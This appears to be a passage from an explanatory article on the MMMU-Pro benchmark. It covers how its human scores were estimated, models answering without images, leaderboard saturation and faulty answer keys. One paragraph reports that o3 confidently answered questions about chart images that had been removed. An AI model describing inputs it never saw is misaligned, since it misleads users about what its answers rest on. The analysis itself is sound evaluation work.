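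Reading the words in the screenshots was a minor problem. GPT-4o copied out the text with about 92% accuracy, and telling it to do so before answering changed its score by only 0.3 points. Yue and colleagues examined 60 of its mistakes on the screenshots and attributed 46% of them to reasoning, compared with 26% of mistakes on the original test, although the earlier figure was for a different model, GPT-4V. They concluded that handling the text and image together made the reasoning harder.

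### Where the human scores for MMMU-Pro come from

Yue and colleagues estimated the human scores for MMMU-Pro from the students' old answers to 577 of its 1,730 questions, without testing anyone again. The four-option scores match a simple recount of those answers. The Medium students, for example, got 474 of the 577 right, or 82.1%.

To estimate the human scores with ten options, the team kept every correct answer that came with a written solution and treated the others as guesses. The Medium students had 462 correct answers with written solutions. The team added 4 lucky guesses for the 45 answers without them, giving 466 of 577, or 80.8%.

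The 4 comes from multiplying the 45 unexplained answers by their share of all answers (45/577), which gives 3.5, rounded up. That share is unrelated to the chance of guessing correctly, which is about one in ten, but the error hardly matters here because a tenth of 45 is 4.5. For the Best students, the same formula also gives 4, but the published total includes only 2. Using 4 would raise their score from 85.4% to 85.8%.

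The human estimate depends on two assumptions. Yue and colleagues assumed that a student who had solved a question with four options would also solve it with ten, and that students would do equally well from a screenshot. The first assumption is reasonable for a calculation that leads to one number, but weaker for a question where the student eliminated three options and then wrote down a reason for the fourth. The team calls the estimate conservative because it removes lucky guesses, but it also assumes that none of the new options would have misled anyone, which could make it too high. There are no human answers to the other 1,153 questions. The team acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that using an approximation "introduces potential biases" into the human scores.

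### Answering without the images

The filter removed questions that four models from 2024 could answer without images. Newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without images too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave three of these newer models the four-option version of MMMU-Pro without the images and did not mention that anything was missing.

| Model | Correct without images | Correct with images |
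|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 of 1,730 (47.9%) | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 of 1,730 (49.6%) | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 of 1,730 (44.6%) | 81.0% |

Guessing would give a score of about 25%. After the same correction for guessing as for GPT-4o above, the models could answer between 26% and 33% of the questions from the text alone. They may have relied on knowledge of the subject, hints in the options or memory of the published test, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

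Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 questions, a quarter of the test. This overstates the problem, because if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions, leaving only about 730. On the 428 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%, both about 8 or 9 points lower than on the full test. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68%. The models do use the images, since with them each model answered most of the questions that none had answered correctly without them.

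How researchers remove the images also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. They argue that tests that ask a model to guess therefore underestimate how well it can do without the image.

Other exams show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% on the Vietnamese questions in *VMMU* without the images, compared with 26% for guessing. *VMMU* attributes such results mainly to ordinary exam techniques like ruling out options.

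The closest evidence for o3 comes from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. OpenAI removed all the images and found that o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This measures whether a model will report that the images are missing, not how many MMMU questions o3 could answer correctly from the text alone. Still, a fluent description of a diagram in one of o3's answers is poor evidence that o3 used the diagram.

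How much this matters depends on why o3 is being compared with the students. The students could take the same shortcuts, and a question about the Grange still tests knowledge of history even if nobody looks at the cartoon. But o3's score of 82.9% can't be taken as a measure of how well it understands images.

### o3's retest and the end of the benchmark

Vals AI has tested dozens of models on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, with one attempt per question. On this version, o3 scored 80.4%, 1.7 points below the students' Medium expert score of 82.1%. On the original MMMU, o3 was 0.3 points above the Medium score. GPT-5 scored 81.5% on the four-option version, also slightly below Medium. Both models' gaps on this version could be due to chance, especially since the human score is based on only 577 questions. The retest supports the view that o3 and the Medium students were about level, but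 not the claim that o3 was ahead.

Vals AI measured GPT-4o at 64.0%, close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues found for a slightly earlier release, which is some reason to trust its set-up. However, its scores for the three models that Asadi and colleagues tested are much higher than theirs: 83.2% for GPT-5.1, 81.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both groups used the same four-option format, and the gaps of 6 to 13 points are presumably due to differences in prompts, settings or how they extracted the answers. At least one Vals AI score also appears to reflect a technical failure. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, worse than guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%.

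By 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the list with 90.6%, and six models scored above the Best expert score of 88.6%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because it considers it saturated, meaning the leading models score too close together for the test to separate them. The models in third to twelfth place are within 1.3 points of each other, not much more than the standard error of a single score.

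Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, describe this as a recurring cycle in which researchers publish a difficult test and the next generation of models soon solves it. They add that a high score at that stage may partly reflect tuning to the test's format. MMMU-Pro was meant to stay difficult for newer models, and its four-option version did so for about two years.

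The official MMMU-Pro score is a different measure and is not comparable with these figures. OpenAI reported 79.5% for GPT-5.2 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4 without tools such as code execution, and about a point higher with them. The same models scored 86.7% and 87.5% in Vals AI's four-option runs. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that its MMMU-Pro score averages the standard and picture-only settings, and it presumably used the same method for the later models.

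GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points above the official version's estimated Medium human score (80.8%) and about 4 points below the estimated Best score (85.4%). That put it in March 2026 roughly where o3 had been on the original test eleven months earlier. Newer models probably score higher, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 88.8% on the four-option version.

### Wrong answer keys

The leading models may be missing some points because the answer key is wrong. A model that solves a question correctly loses the point if the official answer is wrong, so if a share *w* of the official answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 1 − *w*. A model can score higher than that only by matching some of the key's errors, whether by chance, through similar faulty reasoning or because it has memorized the key.

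*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that errors in the answer key limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a text-only exam benchmark, to about 96%.

For the original MMMU, the only estimate of annotation errors is early and rough. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes and attributed three (2%) to errors in the test's annotation. GPT-4V got about 44% of the test set wrong, so this suggests that just under 1% of all questions have a faulty key and that the ceiling is about 99%. With only three cases, the true share of faulty questions could be as high as 2.5%.

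MMMU-Pro probably inherited many of these errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that new benchmarks often copy wrong answers from the older ones they build on. The MMMU-Pro reviewers looked at each question again, but mainly to check the new options and whether the image was relevant.

A later audit produced a far higher estimate. In *DatBench* (2026), the data company DatologyAI took the 855 MMMU-Pro questions that all its small test models had answered incorrectly and had GPT-5.2 examine each one with its image and official answer. GPT-5.2 marked 256 of the official answers as wrong, which is 14.8% of the whole test. DatologyAI discarded those questions and others that GPT-5.2 found ambiguous or too blurry to read, a total of 420 out of 1,730 (24.3%).

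If all 256 keys that GPT-5.2 rejected were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6% in the Vals AI run, missing about 162 questions, so it gave the official answer on at least 94 of the 256. Claude may have memorized some wrong answers, but the simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 rejected many correct keys. DatologyAI had instructed GPT-5.2 to mark a key as wrong when in doubt, because the company preferred losing good questions to keeping bad ones. The audit could also have missed errors, since it skipped any question where at least one small model's answer matched the key.

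The share of questions with wrong answer keys is therefore uncertain, and it matters more as scores rise. At o3's level, wrong keys on 1% of the questions made little difference. For a model at 90.6%, wrong keys could account for anywhere from a tenth of the remaining mistakes to most of them. Subject specialists could settle this by re-solving the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 missed, about five per subject.
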